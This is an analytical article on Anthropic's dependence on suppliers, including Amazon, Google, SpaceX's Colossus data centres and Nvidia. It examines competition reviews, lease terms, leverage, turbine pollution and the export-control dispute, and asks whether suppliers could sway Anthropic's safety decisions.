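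Ordinary disclosure rules do little to reveal these overlapping roles. Anthropic's filing defines its principal shareholders and related parties by voting shares, so Amazon and Google fall outside the sections that investors would usually check for conflicts of interest. Cape Fear Advisors found that Alphabet's 2026 filings describe Anthropic only as "a private company".

### What the competition authorities found

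Competition authorities can demand contracts that outsiders never see. In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed Anthropic's relationships with Amazon and Google to decide whether either amounted to a merger. British law allows the CMA to treat a minority investment as a merger if the investor gains "material influence" over the other company's policy.

In September 2024 the CMA closed its Amazon review without deciding whether Amazon had gained material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's UK revenue was below the £70 million threshold for an investigation, and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small to meet the alternative test. In November the CMA concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. The Google decision is the best official evidence that Anthropic was running itself, but it doesn't cover Amazon and is two years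 old. Anthropic has since signed the $121.3 billion contract and accepted funding tied to revenue targets.

The revenue threshold would also be unlikely to protect Amazon in a new review. If only 1% of Anthropic's revenue came from the UK, that would have been about $170 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff published a report on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They found that the cloud companies had varying rights to be consulted, to exercise some control and to limit the developers' dealings with others. The developers also had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could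 not get.

The findings of the FTC's staff, who had examined the companies' internal documents, support Anthropic's warning about its plans. The staff didn't accuse anyone of misusing the information or breaking the law. The CMA and FTC findings are compatible, because an investor can have a right to be consulted without enough power to direct a company's policy. Neither authority asked whether the cloud companies had made a developer less careful about safety.

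### Looking for influence on safety decisions

There appears to be no public evidence that Amazon or Google has influenced a safety decision at Anthropic. No published email or testimony describes either company asking it to release a model early, weaken a test or drop a policy position.

This is some evidence of independence, though less than it would be for OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit produced hundreds of internal documents about OpenAI and Microsoft, and the dispute over the tests in India became public only because former employees talked. No comparable case has exposed Anthropic's dealings with its suppliers, so the public would probably not know if Amazon had made a quiet request in 2025.

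Anthropic's stated reason for not slowing down on its own is competition. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that slowing frontier development would be useful only if the whole industry did it. This is enough to explain the policy without assuming that Amazon or Google influenced it, although a company worried about its suppliers might prefer to give the same reason.

According to the amended filing, Anthropic may "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Crossing it would trigger additional safety requirements. If those requirements delayed a profitable model as Google's revenue targets approached, Anthropic would face a harder test of its independence, and its decision would be stronger evidence than any statement.

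### Several chips and leased data centres

Anthropic's main defence is to use several suppliers. It runs its models on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD chips, and spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip across clouds. If Amazon delivered late or raised its price, Anthropic could move some work to Google, so both companies have less leverage over it.

The software can move work only if another supplier has machines free. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, and says it cost significantly more than compute under its long contracts. That was the main reason an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. Replacing a large supplier in a hurry would presumably cost much more. Patience also points out that the big cloud companies own most of the capacity, so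 they still have considerable influence over Anthropic's costs however it divides its orders.

Smaller suppliers rarely compete with Anthropic, but they may fail to deliver. Patience reports that Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a specialist cloud company, after Lambda missed a lease deadline. Nscale, another specialist, had not found the financing it needs to provide up to $44.6 billion of capacity. If such suppliers fail to deliver, Anthropic is likely to need Amazon and Google more.

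The larger change is Anthropic Direct, under which Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centres. Partner companies find the land and power and run the buildings. Anthropic commits to a building before choosing the chips, so it can install whichever kind is available when the site is ready. The first of these data centres opened in 2026.

With Anthropic Direct, a rival cloud company can't give Anthropic's machines to its own researchers in a shortage, and it has less opportunity to watch how Anthropic uses them. But some of Anthropic's cloud and chip suppliers have provided capital or credit support for the construction, according to Global Data Center Hub. Cape Fear Advisors also describes a financing company that bought Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic, so Anthropic could leave Google's cloud and still need Google to keep designing good chips.

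Broadcom, the chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic, becomes much more important under this arrangement, with leases totaling $161.2 billion. When it accepts notes instead of cash rent, it adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow in five years to about $1.56 billion at the normal 9% rate, or about $1.90 billion at the 13% rate that applies during a breach. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the loan creates potential conflicts of interest.

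Broadcom is still a safer supplier than Google in some respects. It doesn't sell a rival to Claude, and it depends far more on Anthropic's business. Cape Fear Advisors puts the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments at 39% of revenue for Broadcom, 4.1% for Google's parent Alphabet and 1.5% for Amazon. Broadcom has also guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion that the financing company owes. It would be badly hurt if Anthropic stopped paying, so it can't easily threaten to stop supplying it. Like any lender, though, Broadcom would have reason to worry about a safety pause that reduced Anthropic's revenue.

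Anthropic's longest obligations are for electricity. Some of its power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, with payments that rise annually and are due whether or not it uses the capacity. Some sites will generate their own electricity from gas, and Anthropic has agreed to cover the fuel costs without a cap. Its chip leases with Broadcom last five years, so it can change chips several times before the 20-year agreements end. Shrinking the company would be harder, even if Anthropic concluded that building larger models had become too dangerous.

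## Anthropic and SpaceX: renting computers and power from a rival

Most of the $5.0 billion of short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026 probably came from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX also develops a competing chatbot, Grok, whose maker, xAI, it acquired in February. That month Musk called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" on X, but in May he leased the company one of the world's largest data centres.

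### Why both companies wanted a deal

At a developer conference on 6 May, Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter, when Anthropic had planned for 10. The company ran short of computers and frustrated customers by limiting how much they could use Claude. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that SpaceX offered all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, within a month. This was much faster than usual, since Anthropic normally has to obtain compute 12 to 18 months ahead. The data centre held more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and could supply more than 300 megawatts of capacity. Anthropic immediately raised the limits for Claude Code and its Opus models.

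SpaceX, by contrast, had spare computing capacity. xAI had built Colossus 1 in 2024 to train Grok, but Grok never had enough users to fill it, and xAI had moved its training to a larger site, Colossus II. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Grok was earning less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. The Information reported that xAI was getting only 11% of the potential work out of its chips, although Axios notes that weak demand may explain only part of this.

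SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public in June. Without a tenant, it might have had to write off billions of dollars' worth of unused chips just before the sale. Once Anthropic was a customer, SpaceX could present itself to investors as a cloud provider.

### Why critics call xAI less cautious

Musk would probably object to xAI being called less cautious. He spent years warning that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and says this fear led him to help found OpenAI. But in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded leading developers on their safety practices and gave xAI a D and Anthropic a C+. The grades partly measure how much a company discloses, so a secretive company can score worse than its practices deserve.

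The same month, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless. xAI published a short report the following month and also has a safety framework.

Grok's record in use is harder to dismiss as a paperwork problem. Newswav's *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* reports that in early 2026 Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised depictions of women in nine days, as well as images of minors. Regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States opened investigations. These were failures to prevent misuse, and they are weaker evidence of how xAI would handle a model with dangerous hacking or biological abilities. Still, by letting its product do this on such a scale, xAI accepted a risk that Anthropic says it would not accept.

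### What each side filed

Anthropic announced the deal without giving a price or an end date. The terms came out over the next six months and kept changing.

| Date in 2026 | Who described the terms | Price | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX, in its first public prospectus | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all | On 90 days' notice |
| Late May | Musk, on X | Not stated | A 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice |
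| 12 June | SpaceX, in its final prospectus | $1.25 billion a month, for about 325,000 GPUs | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| September | Anthropic, in a confidential draft prospectus | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly on 90 days' notice |
| 26 October | Anthropic, in its public prospectus | Up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything | On 90 days' notice, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

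Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) and most other early coverage treated the agreement as a three-year contract. Musk objected that SpaceX had not committed to three years. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him saying the short term was "our request, not Anthropic's". He had told Anthropic that SpaceX might need the machines back if compute became very scarce, but promised "a reasonable off-ramp".

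Musk's figure of 180 days and SpaceX's filings are probably consistent. If neither side could give notice in the first three months, and the lease ended 90 days after notice, the shortest possible lease was about 180 days. The three-year total was what Anthropic would pay if neither side ended the lease early.

The exit clause also helped SpaceX keep the contracts private. US companies must generally file contracts on which their business substantially depends. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that the Anthropic agreements did not meet this test. SpaceX argued that either side could leave without penalty, and that in a shortage it could "easily" give the machines to other customers or use them itself.

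The later agreements bound both companies for longer. Under the June terms, either could have given notice in about August and left by early November. Under the October terms, the earliest exits are in early April 2027 for one agreement and the end of May for the other. The total also nearly tripled. According to 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*, a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, the total had already reached $84.5 billion in the September draft, so Anthropic seems to have added $36 billion in the last few weeks before its public filing.

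### Musk's claim that he can take the computers back

Musk said he agreed to the lease after spending a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff, asking how they ensured that Claude was good for humanity. He came away impressed. He then wrote that SpaceX reserved the right "to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

No published contract term includes this condition. Roytburg reported that the official announcement omitted it and that it was unclear whether the contract contained it. The exit terms that both companies later filed include notice periods but no test of harm. SpaceX did not file the agreements themselves, so the unpublished text could contain such a clause, but in its letter to the SEC, SpaceX described the right to leave only in terms of 90 days' notice.

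Musk also did not say who would decide whether Claude had harmed humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumes that Musk would decide himself, and calls this a new kind of supply-chain risk. A supplier's safety condition could do some good if it named a specific failure and let an independent body judge whether it had occurred, but "harm humanity" does neither. Three months earlier, Musk had accused Anthropic of hating Western civilization, so he might apply the phrase to Claude's political answers as readily as to a dangerous ability. He also runs a competitor that would benefit if he decided against Claude.

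The legal wording would matter most before the initial periods end in 2027. Without a harm clause, SpaceX would presumably break the contract if it suddenly cut Anthropic off before then. Anthropic could sue, but it would lose customers long before a court could act. Once the initial periods are over, SpaceX can leave for any reason, including a commercial one. A harm clause would then only let SpaceX skip the 90-day wait.

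In July a user on X suggested that Musk could kill Anthropic by cutting off its computers. Musk replied that he had been wrong about the company and that it now led the field. "I would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly," he wrote, according to the Star-Telegram. The promise still allows a gradual withdrawal, which he also offered in May.

A post on X doesn't bind SpaceX, and Musk often changes his mind. By November he was again mocking Anthropic's fears about AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). But he has a commercial reason to keep this promise. Google and the start-up Reflection AI also rent from SpaceX under similar exit clauses, and they would notice if SpaceX cut off a tenant overnight. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg in May that there was an 80% chance the deal would still exist in two years, and that the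 remaining risk was mostly Musk.

There is no public sign that Musk has used the statement to ask for a change in Claude or in Anthropic's safety policies. It would be harder to see whether Anthropic is holding back in anticipation of pressure from him. One possible check is whether its researchers have criticised Grok since May as bluntly as Marks did in 2025.

### Who would lose more

SpaceX said in its October report that an unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, up from 19.5% in the second quarter. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that this customer is Anthropic, which has overtaken the US government. The next-largest customer, probably several government agencies counted together, provided 16.6%, according to *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光* (杨).

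Customer B paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the quarter, almost exactly what Anthropic says it spent on short-term compute. If Bloomberg is right, SpaceX received about half of the $9.86 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter. Each company is becoming more dependent on the other. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter. If Google's payments of $920 million a month began in October and nothing else changed, Anthropic would provide about 43% of SpaceX's revenue.

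A large share of revenue doesn't by itself give Anthropic leverage. SpaceX would lose little if it could find another tenant within the 90-day notice period, as it told the SEC it could. The cost of ending the deal therefore depends on the market for compute.

Anthropic earned about $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter. At that average rate, SpaceX's machines would support about $5.3 billion of revenue a month. If Anthropic lost them, it would save the $3.1 billion rent and be about $2.2 billion a month worse off. SpaceX would lose the rent but save some electricity and labour. Assuming those savings are $0.3 billion a month, it would be $2.8 billion a month worse off. Both companies' losses would begin only after the three months' notice.

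| Assumed market | Time to replace the other side | Anthropic's exit cost | SpaceX's exit cost | Who has leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe shortage of compute | Anthropic 12 months, SpaceX 3 | $19.8 billion | $0 | SpaceX |
| Balanced | 9 months each | $13.2 billion | $16.8 billion | Anthropic, narrowly |
| Glut | Anthropic 3 months, SpaceX 15 | $0 | $33.6 billion | Anthropic |

These figures are rough. Anthropic would lose less if it cut research instead of service to customers, and more if customers left permanently. But the ranking in the first and last rows would stay the same even if the figures were fairly far off.

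The market at the end of 2026 looks closest to the first row. Anthropic's plans also leave a gap in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors found in the amended prospectus that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of its $213.8 billion in conditional or cancellable commitments after September 2027. SpaceX can give notice nine months earlier. Anthropic has plenty of cash after its public offering, but it can't use that cash to speed up unfinished data centres.

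On a podcast in November, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could exploit this by cancelling the agreements when compute was scarce and signing new ones at two or three times the price, leaving Anthropic little choice. Musk answered that the clause could also hurt SpaceX, because its income would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap. *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a report on the exchange by the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes him as adding that neither side should complain about its winnings or losses in this casino.

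Google's contract suggests that Palihapitiya's prices are plausible. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or roughly $8,400 per GPU. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid about $3,800 per GPU. Google may be renting newer chips, which would explain some of the difference. The October terms don't show how many GPUs Anthropic now gets.

But Anthropic would do better to give up the machines if the rent rose by more than about 70%, because on the third-quarter average they would then cost more than they bring in. It might pay more than that for a few months to avoid turning customers away or to keep a training run going, but it has less reason to accept a tripled price until 2029.

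After Anthropic filed an updated prospectus on 10 November, reports followed that it might stop renting from SpaceX after mid-2027. Musk said SpaceX would be glad to have the capacity back but suspected the opposite would happen, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops, because Anthropic has said it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, including its own leased chips under Anthropic Direct.

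In May, SpaceX and Anthropic badly needed each other, because SpaceX had unused machines and an approaching share sale, while Anthropic was turning away usage. SpaceX has since found more customers, so it could more easily manage without Anthropic, but it now has public shareholders who would see a large part of its revenue disappear if Anthropic left. Anthropic now has more money and more orders with other suppliers, but it runs far more of its business on SpaceX's machines. The agreements are probably safest for both companies until early 2027. After that, leverage could shift between them whenever the price of compute changes.

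### What the rent does for Grok

At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX, a competitor, about $37 billion a year. SpaceX already owns the data centres, so much of the rent should be profit. In May, an analyst estimated that Colossus 1 alone would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion of annual revenue, of which SpaceX would keep more than $2.5 billion in cash. The rent turned out to be several times higher than that revenue estimate, although it also covered part of Colossus II.

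SpaceX can spend this money on its own AI. According to its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting out other capacity. In November, SpaceX announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas. Musk expects to add about 10 gigawatts in 2027 to the 1.7 gigawatts that SpaceX had in September. If even a small part of that capacity goes to Grok, Anthropic will have helped pay to strengthen a rival that Anthropic's own staff have called reckless.

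So far, though, the rentals seem to have taken computers away from Grok. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Musk told employees SpaceX was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and would earn more by renting out computers than by using them all for its own products. In August he briefly renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He made some of them justify their GPU use every week and warned that anyone who wasted GPUs could lose their job.

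This may not last. SpaceX says the contracts let it earn money from its computers while keeping the option to use them for its own models later. Anthropic is therefore paying to keep machines running that SpaceX could take back for Grok on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end. If Musk came to believe Grok could catch up, he might value the machines more than the rent.

SpaceX would probably have rented out Colossus 1 eventually without Anthropic, since it found other tenants later in the year. But Anthropic was the first large customer and arrived a month before the public offering, when SpaceX most needed to convince investors that it had a cloud business. Several analysts thought that convincing investors was the main reason for the deal. SpaceX will keep any money it raised because of the deal, even if Anthropic leaves.

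### The turbines

xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, much faster than a utility can normally connect a site of that size. To get electricity sooner, it brought in gas turbines and generated its own. According to Willison, the turbines first ran without pollution controls or permits under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, because xAI classified them as temporary. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, counted 35 turbines on the site in spring 2025. That July the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15.

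xAI installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus II. State officials there also treated the turbines as temporary, which let xAI start running them without an air permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave formal notice that it would sue over the Memphis turbines in June 2025 and over the Southaven turbines in February 2026. Many people living near the Memphis site are Black, and their neighbourhoods already had heavy industry.

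Willison writes that credible reports link Colossus to a rise in hospital admissions connected with poor air. The link is plausible because gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone. Proving how much harm one site did is hard in a city with so many other sources of pollution. A convincing study would compare admissions before and after the turbines started, and between places upwind and downwind of them. But permit rules exist so that regulators can limit emissions before people are hospitalized, and xAI started its turbines without that check.

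Even people who usually defend data centres were uneasy about the deal. Andy Masley, a writer known for rebutting exaggerated claims about their water and land use, said he "would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center".

Anthropic is partly responsible for what the turbines emit now, although it did not install them and they were running long before it arrived. Chips use far more power when they are working than when they are idle, so a tenant that fills a half-used data centre probably causes its owner to burn more gas. Any tenant could argue that someone else might have rented the machines and done the same, so that is a weak defence.

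Anthropic also took on SpaceX's legal risk. If a court or regulator ordered SpaceX to switch off turbines at a site without enough grid power, Anthropic would lose computers because of a dispute it had no part in. As SpaceX's largest customer, Anthropic is well placed to ask for better pollution controls, especially when the two companies renegotiate. The terms they have published cover price, capacity and notice.

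### Utilities and Anthropic's electricity pledges

Developers can use turbines to avoid waiting for a utility. A data centre can't move once built, and in much of the United States only one utility may serve a given site, so the developer faces the hold-up problem again, with a supplier it can't replace at all. Before construction, a developer can choose between sites, but the local utility largely controls when each one gets power. In Memphis, xAI needed approval for a large connection from the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. In November 2024 the board approved 150 megawatts, about half the capacity Anthropic later rented at Colossus 1.

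Utilities are a less worrying source of pressure on safety decisions than cloud providers. They don't sell chatbots, and regulators usually oversee their prices, so a utility has little reason to care which model Anthropic releases or when. Their leverage mostly affects how quickly a developer can grow and what it pays.

Some elected officials now want to slow data centre construction. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship in November 2026, campaigned for a pause in approvals of new data centres. Deutsche Bank analysts warned that SpaceX's expansion in the state might be late. Palihapitiya's argument depended on this kind of policy, because a pause would make existing data centres more valuable. An industry-wide pause could therefore strengthen SpaceX's position against Anthropic.

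Anger over household electricity bills is one reason for such proposals. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. It also said it would help bring new power generation online and, until then, cover any price increases its demand caused for other customers. These pledges could be expensive, but they are in Anthropic's interest because local opposition can delay a data centre by years.

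The pledge on grid upgrades is fairly easy to check, because a utility can send a bill for a new substation. The pledge on prices is harder to check, because someone has to estimate what households would have paid without the data centre, and utilities, Anthropic and consumer groups may well disagree about that estimate.

The pledges also fit Colossus badly. Anthropic made them for data centres that partners develop for its own use. For space it leases in existing data centres, it said only that it was exploring further ways to address its effect on prices. The pledges on electricity costs don't address air pollution either, and on-site turbines may spare local households a higher bill while making their air worse. Anthropic will have a say from the start in the gas-powered sites that partners are building for it, so it will find it harder to blame a landlord for pollution there.

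As part of the May deal, Anthropic told SpaceX that it was interested in developing several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit. Solar-powered satellites would not need electricity from a utility or turbines, but someone would have to launch them, and SpaceX would be the obvious choice.

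## Anthropic and Nvidia: arguing for limits on a supplier's sales

The computers that Anthropic rents from SpaceX run on Nvidia chips, as do many of those it rents elsewhere. Yet since early 2025 Anthropic has pressed the US government to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. If depending on a supplier makes a developer keep quiet, we would expect Anthropic to have softened its campaign after November 2025, when Nvidia agreed to invest in it. Comparing Anthropic's statements from before and after the deal would test this.

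### The quarrel of 2025

American companies design the best AI chips, and Anthropic argues that the US government could slow Chinese developers and preserve the US lead by keeping those chips from them. Anthropic recommended stronger export controls in March 2025, and Semafor contrasted its position with those of Microsoft and Nvidia.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published its "Diffusion Rule", which limited exports of advanced AI chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) around the world. On 30 April, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) urged the Commerce Department to keep and strengthen such controls. It called for adjusting the rule's tiers of countries according to their security and smuggling risks, and for more enforcement funding. As examples of smuggling, it cited chips hidden in "prosthetic baby bumps" and others packed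 with live lobsters.

Nvidia answered that American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales", according to Fortune. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* reports that Nvidia also accused Anthropic of using policy to suppress competition.

TechSpot explained that both smuggling stories were based on real cases. In 2023, Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people who were moving 70 high-end "computer display cards" with 617 pounds of lobsters. The woman with the false belly was carrying 202 Intel processors, which are general-purpose computer chips. Anthropic was right that people smuggle chips in odd ways, but the second case did not involve Nvidia or AI accelerators.

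The Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule in May. In June Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters at a technology fair in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He said Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July, Anthropic welcomed much of it but still called strict export controls a crucial next step.

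### The November 2025 deal

On 18 November 2025, Anthropic announced partnerships with Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, running on Nvidia chips, and to contract for up to another gigawatt of capacity. Nvidia pledged to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion (Bowden, 2025, *Microsoft and NVIDIA to Invest in Anthropic*).

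Some of Nvidia's money would return to it, because Microsoft would need Nvidia chips to serve Anthropic. Anthropic and Nvidia also began their first technology partnership. Amazon remained Anthropic's main partner for training models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Lands $15 Billion From Microsoft, Nvidia in Expansive Cloud Tie-Up*.

Before the deal, Anthropic risked little with Nvidia by speaking out. Now it could lose a large investment and Nvidia's technical help.

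### What Anthropic said afterwards

Two weeks later Chhabra (2025) testified for Anthropic to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about how China might close the gap in AI. He said AI companies had a responsibility to put America's national security first. He pointed out that in September Anthropic had barred companies from using its models if they were majority-owned from China or other restricted regions, wherever they operated.

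In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Amodei attacked the decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him comparing it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He added a line about bragging that Boeing had made the casings, to mock the idea that the sales helped American industry. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) called it unusual to rebuke an investor in one's own company.

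*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and others published an open letter about open-source AI. Anthropic was the only major company that did not sign it directly. Amodei published his own statement on 27 July, in which he wrote, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China."

In September, Anthropic took its most forceful step by leaving the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. ITI had asked Congress to remove three export-control bills from the annual defence policy bill, and Anthropic supported all three. Curi (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*.

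- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review export licences for sensitive chips before the Commerce Department could approve them for hostile countries.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips, so that smuggled ones were easier to find.
- The MATCH Act aims to get US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Days later, Amodei published an article describing a Chinese lead in AI as a "grave danger" and calling for more measures against China. The article drew attention abroad, and *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported the criticism.

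| | March to mid-November 2025 | December 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | Stronger export controls and more money for enforcement | No powerful chips or chipmaking equipment for China, and three specific bills |
| Tone | Formal policy language, apart from the smuggling stories | "Crazy", and the comparison with North Korea |
| Methods | Submissions and published statements | Testimony, public remarks, support for bills and leaving a trade association |
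| Major public interventions | At least three | At least five |

After the deal, Anthropic kept the same aim, made more specific demands and used harsher language. It clearly didn't go quiet, but the counts are too small to show that it spoke more often.

The deal may have had nothing to do with the harsher tone. In April 2025 Anthropic was defending an existing rule, and by January 2026 it was attacking a decision to let Nvidia sell more. A company that thought chip sales were dangerous would naturally become angrier. Amodei's remarks at Davos were mainly about a government decision, and he might also have criticised Nvidia more directly without the investment. But Anthropic had addressed most of its earlier arguments to the government too, so his focus on the government is weak evidence of restraint.

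### Nvidia's case

Huang accepts some limits on exports. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), he agreed in a sworn interview with House lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that the United States needed to fight smuggling and have strong licensing rules for advanced chips. He wants the government to license sales to China, while Amodei wants it to refuse them.

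Huang argues that export limits help China build its own chip industry. In remarks prepared for the interview, quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he said that restricting American suppliers could leave the Chinese technology company Huawei with a protected home market. Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. The sales pay for Huawei's research and let it produce on a larger scale. Developers also write more software for Huawei's chips, which makes it harder to switch back.

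Huawei could then offer its chips and technical standards to other countries. Huang calls this "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. He thinks Anthropic's policy would slow Chinese AI for a few years and create a lasting competitor to American chip makers.

He also says the limits have already failed. In May 2025 he told investors that China's AI market was worth $50 billion but was "effectively closed to US industry", and that the restrictions had strengthened Chinese competitors and weakened American companies. Nvidia has an obvious interest in believing this, but it could still be true.

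The effect of limiting Nvidia's sales to China depends largely on whether Huawei could make more chips than it sells. If it could, each Nvidia chip kept out of China might give Huawei another order, as Huang fears. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's chips add to what Chinese developers have. Amodei's policy makes most sense in the second case, especially with limits on chipmaking equipment that stop Huawei from expanding production. He said at Davos that the United States was "many years ahead" in its ability to make chips.

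Nvidia's sales in 2026 complicate both arguments. It had US licences to ship H200 chips, but Chinese restrictions blocked some of the sales those licences allowed. Shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July. The restrictions weaken Huang's case for licensed sales, because Beijing seems willing to protect Huawei's market even when Washington lets Nvidia compete. But they support his view of how Huawei grows, because China's government probably thinks that giving Chinese suppliers more customers is worth going without some of Nvidia's chips.

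Huang has had to change his position on smuggling. He once said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. His admission supports Anthropic's claim that smuggling is a real problem, but it doesn't show how many chips reach China or whether Nvidia could have stopped them.

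The hearing followed a crisis at Nvidia. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later. Lawmakers were investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. The House committees had not established that anyone diverted chips in that case. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would extend its Fleet Intelligence system to smaller cloud companies outside the United States, covering more than 100,000 GPUs. This is a step towards the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require, but pressure from Congress explains it better than Anthropic's actions do.

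Anthropic would call Nvidia less cautious about exports, and the House interview offers some support for that view. The committee chairmen, who oppose Nvidia's sales to China, summarise Huang as saying he would sell chips to a company involved in a genocide if the law allowed it. Anthropic, by contrast, turns away some customers it could lawfully serve. Nvidia would reply that leaving China to Huawei is the greater risk.

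### Why the deal did not buy silence

Nvidia had less leverage over Anthropic than its share of the chip market suggests. It sells most of its chips to other companies, including those that rent them to Anthropic, and it can't take chips back after selling them. To cut off Anthropic's supply, Nvidia would have had to hurt its own customers by limiting sales to Microsoft or another cloud provider. It could have withheld technical help or the unpaid part of its investment. But Anthropic could also use Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and it could probably have replaced Nvidia's $10 billion, since Anthropic's February 2026 funding round raised three times as much.

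Nvidia also wanted Anthropic's business, and a public break would have given Anthropic a reason to move more of its work to competing chips. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's campaign made it 2 percentage points more likely that China would stay closed to Nvidia. Even if Nvidia would otherwise have captured the whole $50 billion market, its expected loss would be $1 billion in sales. Anthropic's Azure contract alone was worth $30 billion, and much of that would presumably pay for Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia could therefore tolerate a good deal of criticism and still gain from keeping Anthropic as a customer.

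It seems to have done so. Nvidia bought Anthropic shares around the November 2026 public offering, about two months after Anthropic left ITI. By then Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft had grown to roughly $45 billion. There is no public sign that Nvidia delayed chips or threatened to withdraw money because of the campaign.

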